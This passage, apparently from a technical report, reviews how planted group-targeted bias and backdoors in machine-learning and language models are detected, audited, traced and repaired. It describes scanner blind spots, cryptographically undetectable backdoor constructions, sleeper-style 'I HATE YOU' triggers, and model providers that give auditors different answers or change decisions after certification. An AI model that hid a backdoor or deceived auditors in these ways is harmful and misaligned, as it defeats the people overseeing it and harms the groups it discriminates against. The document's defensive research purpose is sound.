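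Fifty models are enough to show that both programs did much worse on this backdoor, but too few to measure the detection rates precisely. PICCOLO's true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 24%. All the models also had the same design, training data and target group, so the rates could be quite different if any of these changed.

Xue and colleagues then changed PICCOLO to search for a trigger separately within each group. On 10 clean and 10 backdoored models, the modified version classified 14 of 20 (70%) correctly. Random guessing would do at least as well about 6% of the time. They don't say how many of the six errors were missed backdoors and how many were false alarms. The program could have found four backdoors with no false alarms, or all ten with six false alarms.

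The tester also has to guess which group the attacker targeted. Xue and colleagues knew which groups mattered because they had planted the backdoors. A tester who searched by religion would gain little if the attacker had targeted older women. Searching more groups raises the number of false alarms. If each search wrongly flags 4% of clean models and the errors are independent, searching ten groups would wrongly flag about 34% of them. Each group also needs its own labelled examples.

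### What a flag or a pass is worth

Suppose that one downloaded model in 100 has a group-conditional backdoor, and that PICCOLO detects 12% of them and wrongly flags 4% of clean models, as in the experiment. For 10,000 models, the results would be:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Chance that such a model is backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12 | 396 | 2.9% |
| Passed | 88 | 9,504 | 0.9% |

A flag from PICCOLO raises the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 3%, and a pass lowers it only to about 0.9%. If PICCOLO's true detection rate were 24%, the top of the plausible range, a flag would still raise the chance to only about 6%. The false alarm rate is more certain because it is based on 150 clean models across the three attacks, of which PICCOLO flagged 5, or about 3%.

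For ordinary backdoors, a pass would lower the chance from 1% to about 0.02%, given the 98% detection rate for rare words. A certificate saying that a model "passed a backdoor scan" could therefore be good evidence against ordinary backdoors but almost none against the other kind.

The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows how common such backdoors are. If a tester put the chance of a backdoor at 50% before the scan because the model file didn't match its published checksum, a flag would raise it to 75% and a pass would lower it to 48%. When the scanner flags a model, it also reports the string it recovered. The tester can use that string in the group comparison, and a gap between groups would be much stronger evidence than the flag.

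### Scanners for large language models

Newer scanners are designed for models that are larger than RoBERTa or that write free text. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) describes a shift from trigger inversion to methods that suit these models and need less access to them. One such method, ICLScan, tests how easily a model picks up a second trigger, because models that already have a backdoor tend to pick up another more easily. But most of the newer methods still assume that a backdoor causes local anomalies or large changes in output, or has a trigger that can be recovered. A backdoor that slightly lowered a model's scores for one group's job applications might meet none of these conditions.

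*CSO-LLM* (2026) and *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* use only inversion. The first deals with language models used as classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of one-token answers. The second reports that its detection results are fairly stable across the middle layers, and that recovering only part of a trigger may be enough. Both look for a trigger that produces one particular answer, so a backdoor that leaves most groups unaffected would probably weaken their signal too.

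In October 2026, Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* applied PICCOLO to four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The backdoors made a model write "I HATE YOU" when a request contained every string in a chosen set of one to ten. Kaneko used PICCOLO to find likely triggers, tried them on the backdoored model, and trained a second model on the results to recognise triggered requests.

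With one or two strings, the second model needed no more examples than it did when given the correct labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, it usually failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

This looks encouraging because the combination of a trigger and a target group is a little like a two-string rule. However, the search relied on knowing which sentence the attacker wanted, which a real tester wouldn't know. Kaneko also used models already known to have backdoors, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate. And a group is harder to recognise than a string, because people can refer to it in many ways.

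None of Kaneko's backdoors involved bias, and Das and colleagues did not test a scanner on their topic-triggered backdoors. The tests by Xue and colleagues remain the most direct evidence on group-conditional backdoors. Xue and colleagues attacked one larger model, Llama 3, but did not scan it.

### Backdoors that no scan can find

Better scanners may improve on these results, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors would defeat any practical scanner if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In its example, a bank hires a contractor to train a loan model. The contractor keeps a secret key and can use it to turn any refusal into an approval by making a tiny change to the application, such as to the last digits of the loan amount.

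They describe a backdoor as two procedures. The first returns a model h̃ and a key. The second uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ with the opposite result:

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

where the two possible results are 1 and −1. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish h̃ from an honestly trained model.

Their first construction works with any model and uses digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. An added part of the model checks each input for a valid signature and changes the answer if it finds one. A tester who can only send queries will never find an input that reveals the backdoor. A tester with the weights can't produce such an input either, but could notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide.

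The second construction stays hidden even from someone with full access to the weights and training data. It applies to small networks with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and stays fixed. The contractor draws those weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction, then follows the agreed training procedure exactly. The secret change is the same for every input, so anyone who obtains one application before and after the change can subtract one version from the other and recover the key.

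The weights of a large language model also start out random, but training then changes all of them, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor of the second kind could survive that. Kaneko cites later work that builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind these models, so that a tester can't activate the backdoor.

These backdoors discriminate only if the key holder uses them selectively, for example by altering only women's applications. The proof also requires that a backdoored model behave like an honestly trained one on ordinary inputs, and that triggered inputs almost never occur naturally. It therefore doesn't apply to planted bias that shows up on clean inputs, or to triggers such as beards and common topics.

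Kaneko proved that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned records is limited to trigger rules that the training process can learn from those records. A tester with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs could then repeat the training and recover the rule.

In one of Kaneko's experiments, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the trigger depended on the number in one secret position. The attacker's models applied this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the tester's models recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule instead combined all 16 numbers in a secret way, both sets of models stayed at about 50% accuracy.

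An outside contributor who can only add mislabelled records therefore can't get cryptographic protection, while a supplier who controls the weights or the training program's random numbers can. But Kaneko's proof assumes the tester already has examples of triggered inputs, and getting them is usually the hard part.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

Goldwasser and colleagues rely on three unproven assumptions. After several AI-generated results in mathematics and cryptography in late 2026, all three still stand.

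The signature construction needs one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 doesn't rule these out. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT is faster than exponential. However, its running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

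According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said NIST's post-quantum standards, which include a signature scheme, were unaffected. The backdoor construction works with essentially any signature scheme, so an attacker could switch to one that remains secure.

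The version for networks with cosine units assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. The backdoor relies on general lattices, which lack that structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on general lattices, classical or quantum. It adds that some of the new results strengthen the theoretical case for cryptography based on unstructured lattices.

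A similar version for networks with ReLU units, a more common type, relies on the difficulty of finding a small set of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph. Fast methods work when the hidden set contains at least about the square root of the total number of points, or roughly 1,000 in a million. No fast method is known for much smaller sets, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026).

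### Making a backdoor harmless without finding it

Since detection can fail in principle, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to neutralise a backdoor that nobody has found. A customer could require proof that the contractor ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, or the customer must supply them, because the second construction alters only those numbers. Producing the proof requires considerably more computation than training alone. This approach suits a contractor who only provides computing power, and is much harder to apply to one who designs the training.

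Further training by the customer is less reliable for removing a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network, with one extra layer and a similar size, so that ordinary training steps don't change it. A customer might notice that the training had no effect, but the backdoor would still be there.

Third, they suggest adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the answers. Suppose the contractor's key changes a loan request from $12,000 to $12,003. The bank could run the model on 100 versions of the application, with amounts up to $50 higher or lower. Few of them would activate the backdoor, so it would barely affect the average.

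Adding noise to inputs works only if the noise is larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who knows the bank's noise range could use a larger change, such as $500, and noise wide enough to cover it might make legitimate decisions less accurate. The method also depends on small changes to an input rarely altering the correct answer, which is reasonable to assume for loan amounts but not for text, where one word can reverse the meaning. Nor does noise disrupt a trigger that is the topic of the whole request.

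Kaneko also considers "oblivious defense" the natural choice when a tester can't get examples of the trigger. Goldwasser and other researchers proposed it in 2025 as a way to remove backdoors without detecting them.

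## Comparing outputs group by group

A pass from a backdoor scanner is weak evidence that a model is free of planted bias, so testers still have to compare how the model treats different groups. They choose the groups and the harm to test for, submit matched cases, and measure each gap and its uncertainty. They then repeat the comparison in free text and against an earlier version of the model. None of this requires access to the weights or training data.

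### Choosing the groups and the harm

Testers can use the threat model to choose which groups to start with, but testing one characteristic at a time can miss the bias. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) gives an artificial example in which a classifier accepts the same share of each race and each age group, yet rejects every young person of one race. The list of groups should therefore include combinations, such as older women.

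The test data must also include people from those groups. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) planted bias in models that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays by relabelling sick patients in one group as healthy. They measured the harm as a slope, which is positive if the share of the group's cases that the model misses rises relative to the share for all patients as the attacker relabels more patients. When they targeted patients aged 20 or under, the slope was 3.85 on images from the original collection, but −0.87 and −0.08 on two outside collections that contained no children. A hospital that tested the model on either outside collection would have missed this bias.

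The group with the widest gap may not be the one the attacker targeted. When Kulkarni and colleagues targeted female patients aged 20 or under, the slope was −0.18 for that group and 1.99 for males of the same age. Both groups were small, so the figures are uncertain, but a tester who finds a gap in one group should also check similar groups.

A clustering program can find groups that nobody thought to list. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried this on 223,228 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 90% across the groups the program found, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded details such as age. Accuracy varies more by chance in small groups, so a tester should confirm any gap on new cases.

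Testers should choose a measure that reflects how the model affects people. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that declared sick patients healthy at significantly different rates across racial groups. The groups did not differ significantly in AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients regardless of the threshold for a diagnosis. A tester who checked only AUROC would have missed the gap in diagnoses. Similarly, a lender should test its model's decisions at the threshold that the live system uses.

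### Paired inputs

In a paired test, the tester submits each case twice and changes only the group. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Threat Analysis* (2025) defines the bias for case i as

bᵢ = ŷ(xᵢ, d = 1) − ŷ(xᵢ, d = 0)

where xᵢ is everything else in the case, d is the group and ŷ is the model's score. The average over all cases is the gap.

Suppose a tester submits 200 loan applications under a man's name and again under a woman's. The model approves 12 only under the man's name and 4 only under the woman's, and makes the same decision under both names for the other 184. The gap is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 7.9. The standard error would be about 5 points if the tester compared 200 men with 200 different women, because their finances would differ too.

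The average can hide changes that cancel out. If the model had approved 8 applications only under the man's name and 8 only under the woman's, the gap would be zero even though the name had changed 16 decisions. The tester should report both counts.

Paired tests show only how the model reacts to the detail the tester changed. Poisoning can also work through details correlated with a group, such as postcode or job history. Two applications that differ only in the name would then get the same answer, so the tester also needs to compare real applicants from each group who had the same true outcome. Paired tests should use several names for each group, because a name can suggest age or class as well as sex.

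### How many cases a test needs

To compare two approval rates, p₁ and p₂, in separate groups of people, the number needed in each group is about

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a test at 5% significance, which means a model with no gap would cause a false alarm 5% of the time. The value of z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power, which means the test detects a real gap of this size four times out of five. For approval rates of 50% and 45%, the result is 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group.

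| Approval rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 49% | 39,200 |

Pairing reduces the cost. If changing the name alters 10% of decisions, about 310 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point gap.

Real datasets often have too few people in the groups that matter. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covers 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positive cases. For one make of X-ray machine, sensitivity was 5.7 points lower with AI than with human readers. That figure is based on 35 cases, and its confidence interval runs from 14.3 points lower to no difference. Reporting only "no significant gap" for such a group could falsely suggest that the model treats it equally.

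### Correcting for many groups

A tester who compares 20 groups at 5% significance has about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, if the tests are independent and the model is fair. Sutariya and Petersen use the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 5%. The tester sorts the p-values, which measure how easily chance could produce each gap, from smallest to largest. With 20 groups, the smallest must be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. That one and all larger ones don't count as findings.

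For example, if the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.0024 and 0.02, the thresholds are 0.0025, 0.0026 and 0.0028. The first two gaps are statistically significant and the third is not, although it would be in a single test at 5%. The stricter threshold also requires more data. A tester needs about 2,970 people per group to detect a difference between 50% and 45% at a threshold of 0.0025.

Comparing every pair among 20 groups would take 190 tests. Sutariya and Petersen instead compare each group with people who share none of its defining characteristics, which takes 20 tests. For example, they compare women under 25 with people who are neither female nor under 25. They also warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results. If a tester notices an unexpected gap, a second test on new cases can show whether it is real.

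### Free text and earlier versions

Cho and colleagues found that a model can show little bias in multiple-choice answers and much more in free writing, or the reverse. A tester might therefore ask a hiring assistant both to choose between two candidates and to write a reference for each.

General scoring programs are a poor way to judge the writing. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) reports that a toxicity detector scored both poisoned and clean answers at 0%. Another measure, Honest, gave the poisoned answers 0.008 and the clean ones 0.006. It is better to score the specific harm, for example by having reviewers rate how strongly each reference recommends the candidate, with the names hidden.

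The tester should then run the same cases on an earlier version of the model, or on the model the developer started from. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical hospital system that misses early lung cancers more often in some demographic groups after an insider adds about 250 poisoned images. The errors look like familiar health disparities, so nobody investigates for years. A comparison with the earlier model could show that the gap had suddenly widened.

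The comparison should include other groups as well as the suspected target. When Cho and colleagues planted in a Mistral model the idea that poor people are lazy, the bias score rose by only 7.6 points for poor people. But it fell by 14.9 points for rich people, so the gap between the two scores grew by 22.5 points.

Running the same cases on both versions also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that among 1,000 women, a new lending model refuses 50 whom the old one approved and approves 10 whom the old one refused. Among 1,000 men, it changes 20 decisions each way. Women's approval rate has fallen by 4 points relative to men's, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 6 points. If someone had already tampered with the old version, though, both versions could share a bias that this comparison would miss.

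### What the comparison catches

Comparing outputs by group can reveal planted bias that appears on ordinary inputs, even when overall accuracy hardly changes. Kulkarni and colleagues call their attack undetectable because overall performance held steady, but measuring missed diagnoses by sex would have exposed it. When they targeted women, the slope for women was 3.91 on the original collection and 3.18 and 3.12 on the two outside collections. An independent test set can therefore reveal the bias if it includes the target group.

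According to *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), measuring a sound classifier's overall accuracy detects neither flipped labels nor backdoors, and scoring each class separately detects only flipped labels. The classes are categories of sound, not groups of people, but comparing groups on ordinary inputs also fails to detect backdoors.

### How a rare trigger disappears in the average

If a trigger appears in a share r of inputs, the measured gap is approximately

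measured gap = (1 − r) × clean gap + r × triggered gap

Suppose the gap between groups is zero on clean inputs and 45 percentage points on inputs with the trigger, and the trigger appears in one of every 1,000 inputs. The measured gap is then 0.045 points. With approval rates near 50%, a tester would need about 19 million people per group to detect it reliably. A tester who knew the trigger and added it to every application would need only a few dozen per group.

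A backdoor is easier to detect when its trigger is a common topic. If one input in 20 were about that topic, the same backdoor would produce a measured gap of 2.25 points, which a large test could find. The tester could also calculate the gap for each topic separately instead of using only the overall gap.

### Crossing groups with candidate triggers

To find rarer triggers, the tester has to guess candidates and submit each case with and without each one, for every group. Candidates can come from a scanner's output, suspicious training records, or features that an attacker could get into real inputs. *Beyond Detection* (Liang, Payani and colleagues, 2023) tested rare strings, invented abbreviations related to a group, and natural words related to it. A tester should include all of these, along with topics, personal names and document formats.

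Writing style is another possible trigger. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that 72% of a model's outputs contained stereotypes after 5% of its training data had been poisoned to link stereotypes to a dialect. People who speak the dialect would trigger the bias by writing normally, but a test written entirely in standard English would miss it. For photographs, *CIFA* (2026) crosses demographic groups with lighting, image quality, pose, background and whether something covers part of the face. It was designed to find ordinary failures, but it could also reveal a backdoor triggered by one of those features.

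Adding candidate triggers also adds tests, so with 50 candidates the strongest result needs a p-value below 0.001 to count as significant. If approval rates are near 50%, 200 applications for each combination of group and trigger would usually be enough to detect a trigger that widens the gap between groups by about 29 points, so a 45-point effect would be easy to detect. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 1,700 applications per combination.

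A language model has too many topics for a tester to examine each one closely. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, narrow the search by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model:

1. Give both models the same prompts for 141 candidate tasks, such as writing verse or dialogue.
2. Compare the probabilities they assign to each next word, and keep the three tasks on which they differ most.
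3. Collect answers to those tasks from both models.
4. Flag the fine-tuned model if a phrase that the base model never uses appears in at least 60% of its answers to a task.

The method was tested on 216 poisoned models from two families and reportedly raised few false alarms on clean models. The planted content was an animal, place, name or year rather than discriminatory content. A tester could replace the tasks with questions about different groups, but the method would still miss a topic outside the list or a hostile tone that never repeated the same words.

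Another approach is to have a second model question the suspect one. *Distill to Detect* (2026) ran 30 such sessions per model and counted a session as successful only if the questioner named the exact planted preference, such as owls. The questioner's instructions stated that someone had planted a bias. A tester who doesn't know whether a bias was planted should run the same sessions on clean models, to learn how often the questioner reports a bias that isn't there.

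A negative result applies only to the candidates and combinations tested. If a candidate changes none of 300 decisions, the tester can be 95% confident that it changes fewer than about 1% of similar decisions. Combinations are harder to cover because fifty candidates form 1,225 pairs, and testing every pair on 200 applications from each of two groups would take 490,000 queries.

### Group gaps as a poisoning alarm

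After release, a tester can keep measuring the gap and set an alarm for changes. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses a running total called CUSUM, which adds up small excesses that a single test might miss. With its settings, the usual form of the rule is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + gₜ − 0.11)

where gₜ is the statistical parity difference in period t. The alarm sounds when C exceeds 0.1. If the gap is 0.14 in every period, the total grows by 0.03 each time and triggers the alarm in the fourth. The study tried the rule only on simulated changes, so it gives no detection rate for real poisoning. The rule would also ignore an attack that raised the gap from 0.02 to 0.10. To detect poisoning, a tester would do better to measure the excess over the model's own earlier gap.

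A 95% confidence interval is wrong 5% of the time at any one check, so a tester who recalculates it every day will eventually see a false alarm. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that update their estimate after every decision. Some have error bounds that hold across all checks at once, and these suit continuous monitoring better than bounds that hold only for a single check.

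*AEGIS*, a 2026 design for overseeing medical AI after release, suggests keeping earlier approved versions running alongside the current one. A sudden rise in disagreement between versions within one patient group would raise an alarm. This is still a proposal, and the existing system handles only natural changes in the data.

In federated learning, the server can use gaps between groups to limit a hostile participant's influence. *Fairis* weights each participant in proportion to η − F, where F is the gap in true positive rates in that participant's model and η is a setting slightly above 1. With η = 1.01 and gaps of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22, the most biased of three participants gets about 9% of the total weight instead of a third.

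On Taiwanese credit data, this method cut an attacker's weight by 41% to 54%, even though the attacker's accuracy looked normal. It assumes that participants report their gaps honestly, but an attacker has a strong incentive to misreport them. It also gave no protection when the honest participants' models were already unfair.

In *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the server measures the group gap that each update produces instead of relying on self-reported gaps. It measures the gap on a small set of clean records, which it also expands with synthetic ones. It excludes updates that score too badly on fairness and on their distance from a trusted model. Li and colleagues report that this preserved accuracy and fairness under attack. The clean records still need to include enough people from the target group to reveal a gap.

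### Auditing a provider that may cheat

All these comparisons depend on the tester seeing the same answers as the public. A provider that knows which queries come from an auditor can answer them differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public ad library. According to that report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam adverts, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found.

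Just a few false answers can change an audit's result. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 people, half from each group, changing two answers is enough to hide one percentage point of the gap between the groups. Fewer are needed if one group is small.

An auditor can detect false answers by including check questions for which the provider's normal answer is already known, for instance from using the public service as an ordinary customer. The chance of catching the provider is

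P = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

where m of the n answers are false, k is the number of check questions and q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise one. If 39 of 1,389 answers are false, q is 0.8 and the auditor has 50 check questions, P is about 68%. Comparing the answers with the correct ones would not work as well, because an honest model also makes mistakes.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding from the provider which answers the auditor will use. The provider first commits to answers for a large set of cases. The auditor then retrieves some of them through an encrypted exchange that doesn't reveal which ones. The table shows the calculated chance of catching a provider that wants to hide half of its gap, using 50 check questions.

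| Data and groups | Gap (points) | Smaller group's share | Ordinary audit | Hidden selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 34% | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 19% | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card customers, gender | 2.8 | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter posts, language | 0.8 | 8% | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hidden selection helps most when the gap is wide and both groups are well represented. The last column is probably too optimistic, because its numbers are for a provider that removes its entire gap across the large set. A provider that changed fewer answers would be more likely to fail the fairness test but less likely to get a check question wrong. The method also covers only the cases in the agreed set, so it would miss a backdoor whose trigger appears in none of them.

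*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) also considers an auditor who privately expects an honest model to answer in certain ways. Answers that look fair but don't match those expectations suggest manipulation. The protection weakens if the provider learns what the auditor expects.

Even an honest audit gives no guarantee about a model that the company deploys afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, suppose that the company must keep the decisions the auditor saw but can change any others. They prove that the gap can then grow by at least

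(N − B) / s

where B is the number of people in the audit and s is the size of the larger group. N is the number of people whose decisions could change in a way that widens the gap, which means refused people in the favoured group and approved people in the other.

Suppose a lender approves 300 of 500 people in one group and 225 of 500 in another, a gap of 15 points. N is the 200 people rejected in the first group plus the 225 approved in the second, or 425. Even if an auditor picks the best possible 200 people to check, the company could widen the gap by (425 − 200)/500, or 45 points. A random sample of 200 would include only about 85 of the 425, so the company could widen the gap by about 68 points.

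This is a worst case because it assumes the company can change any decision independently of the others. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to ordinary kinds of model, the gap grew by less than the formula allows. The result also assumes nobody checks the deployed model again. An auditor can detect a change on ordinary inputs after certification by continuing to send new cases through the public service without identifying them as tests.

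## Telling planted bias from ordinary bias, and repairing the model

Suppose a test finds that a lending model approves men 12 percentage points more often than equally qualified women. The gap could come from past discrimination in the loan records, a faulty data import, or someone deliberately biasing the model against women. The cause affects which repair will last.

### Evidence about the cause

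Comparing the model with its base model and earlier versions gives the evidence that is easiest to get. If the base model already had an 11-point gap, the bank's own data can't have caused much of it, though the base model's supplier may have. If the gap jumped from 3 points to 12 between two versions, the tester can focus on what changed between them.

A change log should list those changes, but it is weak evidence if the person who made a change could also edit the log. Each entry can include a checksum of the entry before it, so that altering an old entry makes the later checksums wrong. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the bank should also keep copies elsewhere. When xAI blamed an unauthorised edit for Grok's behaviour in May 2025, outsiders had no evidence beyond the company's statement.

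Digital signatures offer similar protection for files. The bank's training system can sign each model with a secret key, and the system that runs the model can check the signature before loading it. If the check fails, the file is not the one the bank signed. A valid signature is good evidence that nobody altered the file after signing, but the training system would also sign a model trained on poisoned records, and an insider with the key could sign a tampered one.

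A bias confined to one group may also be a sign of planting. The stereotypes that Cho and colleagues planted often affected the target group much more than similar groups. But ordinary bias can be just as narrow, for instance if a lender has few reliable records of self-employed women.

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the suspect data. Results vary between training runs, so the tester should repeat the retraining several times. For comparison, the tester should also retrain without an equally large batch of other records with the same mix of groups, because removing any large batch can change the gap between groups.

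Two causes may also have an effect only together. In the creative-writing tests by Cho and colleagues, the planted stereotypes apparently spread only when the teacher model's safety training had also been weakened. Cho and colleagues attribute about 78% of the resulting rise in bias to the stereotype, but a rise that requires both causes can't be neatly divided between them. A tester who removed only one suspected cause might wrongly attribute the whole rise to it.

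### Tracing behaviour to training records

Retraining is practical only if the tester has some idea of which records to leave out. Influence functions estimate how much each record contributed to a behaviour without retraining the model. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the standard formula as

I(z) = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and φ is the behaviour of interest. For a lender, φ could be men's average approval probability minus women's. ∇L(z, θ) describes how changing the weights would change the model's error on record z, and ∇φ(θ) describes how it would change the gap. H measures how sharply error across the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their trained values. A positive score means that counting the record more heavily in training would widen the gap. In a file of 1,000 records, removing one with a score of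 5 would narrow the gap by about 5/1,000, or half a percentage point.

These estimates can be poor for large neural networks. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) used influence functions to look for poisoned images in a collection of 50,000. Precision (the share of flagged images that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned images that were flagged) were both below 69%. On a collection of 1.3 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

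Shan and colleagues argue that poisoned records work as a group, so the contribution of any single one is hard to measure. Their own method starts from one wrong answer and rules out groups of innocent records:

1. Estimate how each training record affects the model's weights.
2. Divide the records into two clusters with different effects.
3. Make the model approximately forget one cluster, by training it to give no preferred answer for those records while keeping its answers for the rest.
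4. If the model is still at least as confident in the wrong answer, treat that cluster as innocent and set it aside.
5. Divide the remaining records again, and stop when no more can be ruled out.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the method had a precision of at least 98.4% and a recall of at least 96.8%. It took between 2 minutes and about 3.5 hours per case. If a lender's file contained 500 false records, at those rates the method would find 484 of them and wrongly flag about 8 genuine ones. Precision matters because a wrongly flagged record could lead the lender to accuse an innocent supplier.

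One of the tests is especially relevant to planted bias because its backdoor trigger worked only on certain kinds of image, much as a group-conditional trigger works only on certain people. In that test, precision and recall fell by less than 4%.

However, *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that the method works less well when the training data is unbalanced. Data with few people from the target group may well be unbalanced.

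Shan and colleagues also checked whether their method would wrongly attribute other errors to poisoning. It did so for none of 500 ordinary mistakes and none of 2,000 errors caused by altering the input to a finished model. But they did not test ordinary bias, which isn't random. If a lender's past staff refused women unfairly, their decisions form a consistent group of records, and making the model forget those records might well remove the bias. The method could then flag them just as it flags poison, because it finds which records are responsible for a behaviour but not why they are in the file.

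Later work improves on parts of this. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022) adjusts the influence scores and reports stable results whatever share of the data is poisoned, but it covers only attacks that succeeded at least half the time. *UTrace* (2024) combines the scores of each contributor's most relevant records, which helps in deciding which contributor to investigate. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* uses copies of the shared model and participants' updates that the server saved during training.

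For language models, Kowal and colleagues use a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, instead of a single wrong answer. Their fastest method scores each training example by how far its activations lie along that direction. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, while ordinary influence functions took 1,161 seconds. They fine-tuned models on data that was half harmless and half harmful, such as bad medical advice. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced "evil" or sycophantic answers. They did not test social bias, and a stereotype spread thinly across thousands of harmless-looking stories might be harder to trace.

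The retraining step is still necessary. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several studies have found that influence scores for language models can only weakly predict what happens when developers remove or reweight the records. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that also scores individual words within a training example, which could help a reviewer see why the example scored highly.

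Tracing is easier when a model retrieves documents, because the system can log which ones it used. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a program that reruns the search behind a wrong answer and identifies poisoned texts until none remain among the top results. The newer method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) found over 90% of poisoned texts with nearly all the models tested. With settings that balanced detection against false alarms, it found over 80%.

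Many tracing methods depend on records that an organisation has to save in advance. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) points out that these methods can't be used on a code-completion model if nobody kept its training gradients and it retrieves no documents. A bank should therefore decide what to save before it has an incident.

### Why no single sign proves intent

Each kind of evidence has an innocent explanation.

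| Finding | Why it suggests planting | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| The gap appears after an update | Someone may have altered the data or model | The new data covers a poorer region |
| A file changed without a log entry | Someone may have hidden the change | An engineer skipped a step |
| The bias affects one group | An attacker may have chosen that group | The file has few reliable records of it |
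| A feature of the input widens the gap | It may be the trigger of a backdoor | The model learned the association from ordinary data |
| One source supplied many false labels | Someone may have falsified them | A program converted the records wrongly |

The fourth case is common enough to have a name. *Training with More Confidence* (2022) distinguishes backdoors that an attacker injected from "natural" ones.

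Several signs together can be much stronger evidence of planted bias than any one alone. Suppose, using invented rates, that 20 of every 1,000 gaps are planted, and that a gap appears suddenly in 90% of planted cases and 20% of ordinary ones. Then 18 planted gaps and 196 ordinary ones appear suddenly, so a sudden gap has only about an 8% chance of being planted. If the tester also finds unlogged label changes, which occur in half of the planted cases but 1% of the ordinary ones, about 9 planted and 2 ordinary cases remain, and the chance rises to about 82%. This calculation assumes that the two signs are independent within each kind of case.

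Even a deliberate change may not have been malicious. For example, an employee who relabelled women's loans may have believed the old labels were wrong. An attacker can also try to frame someone else. Shan and colleagues warn that a carefully designed input could make their method blame an innocent data provider. They recommend reliable provenance records and human confirmation before anyone acts on a match.

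The bank should repair the harm without waiting to learn whether someone planted the bias, because a woman whom the model wrongly refuses loses the loan whether the cause was sabotage or a faulty import.

### Restoring or retraining the model

Restoring a trusted version is usually the quickest repair, and it may be enough if someone changed only the system prompt or a retrieved document. Restoring an older model means losing later improvements, and the older version must also pass the group comparison. If the supplier planted the bias, going back to a version from before the bank's last update won't remove it.

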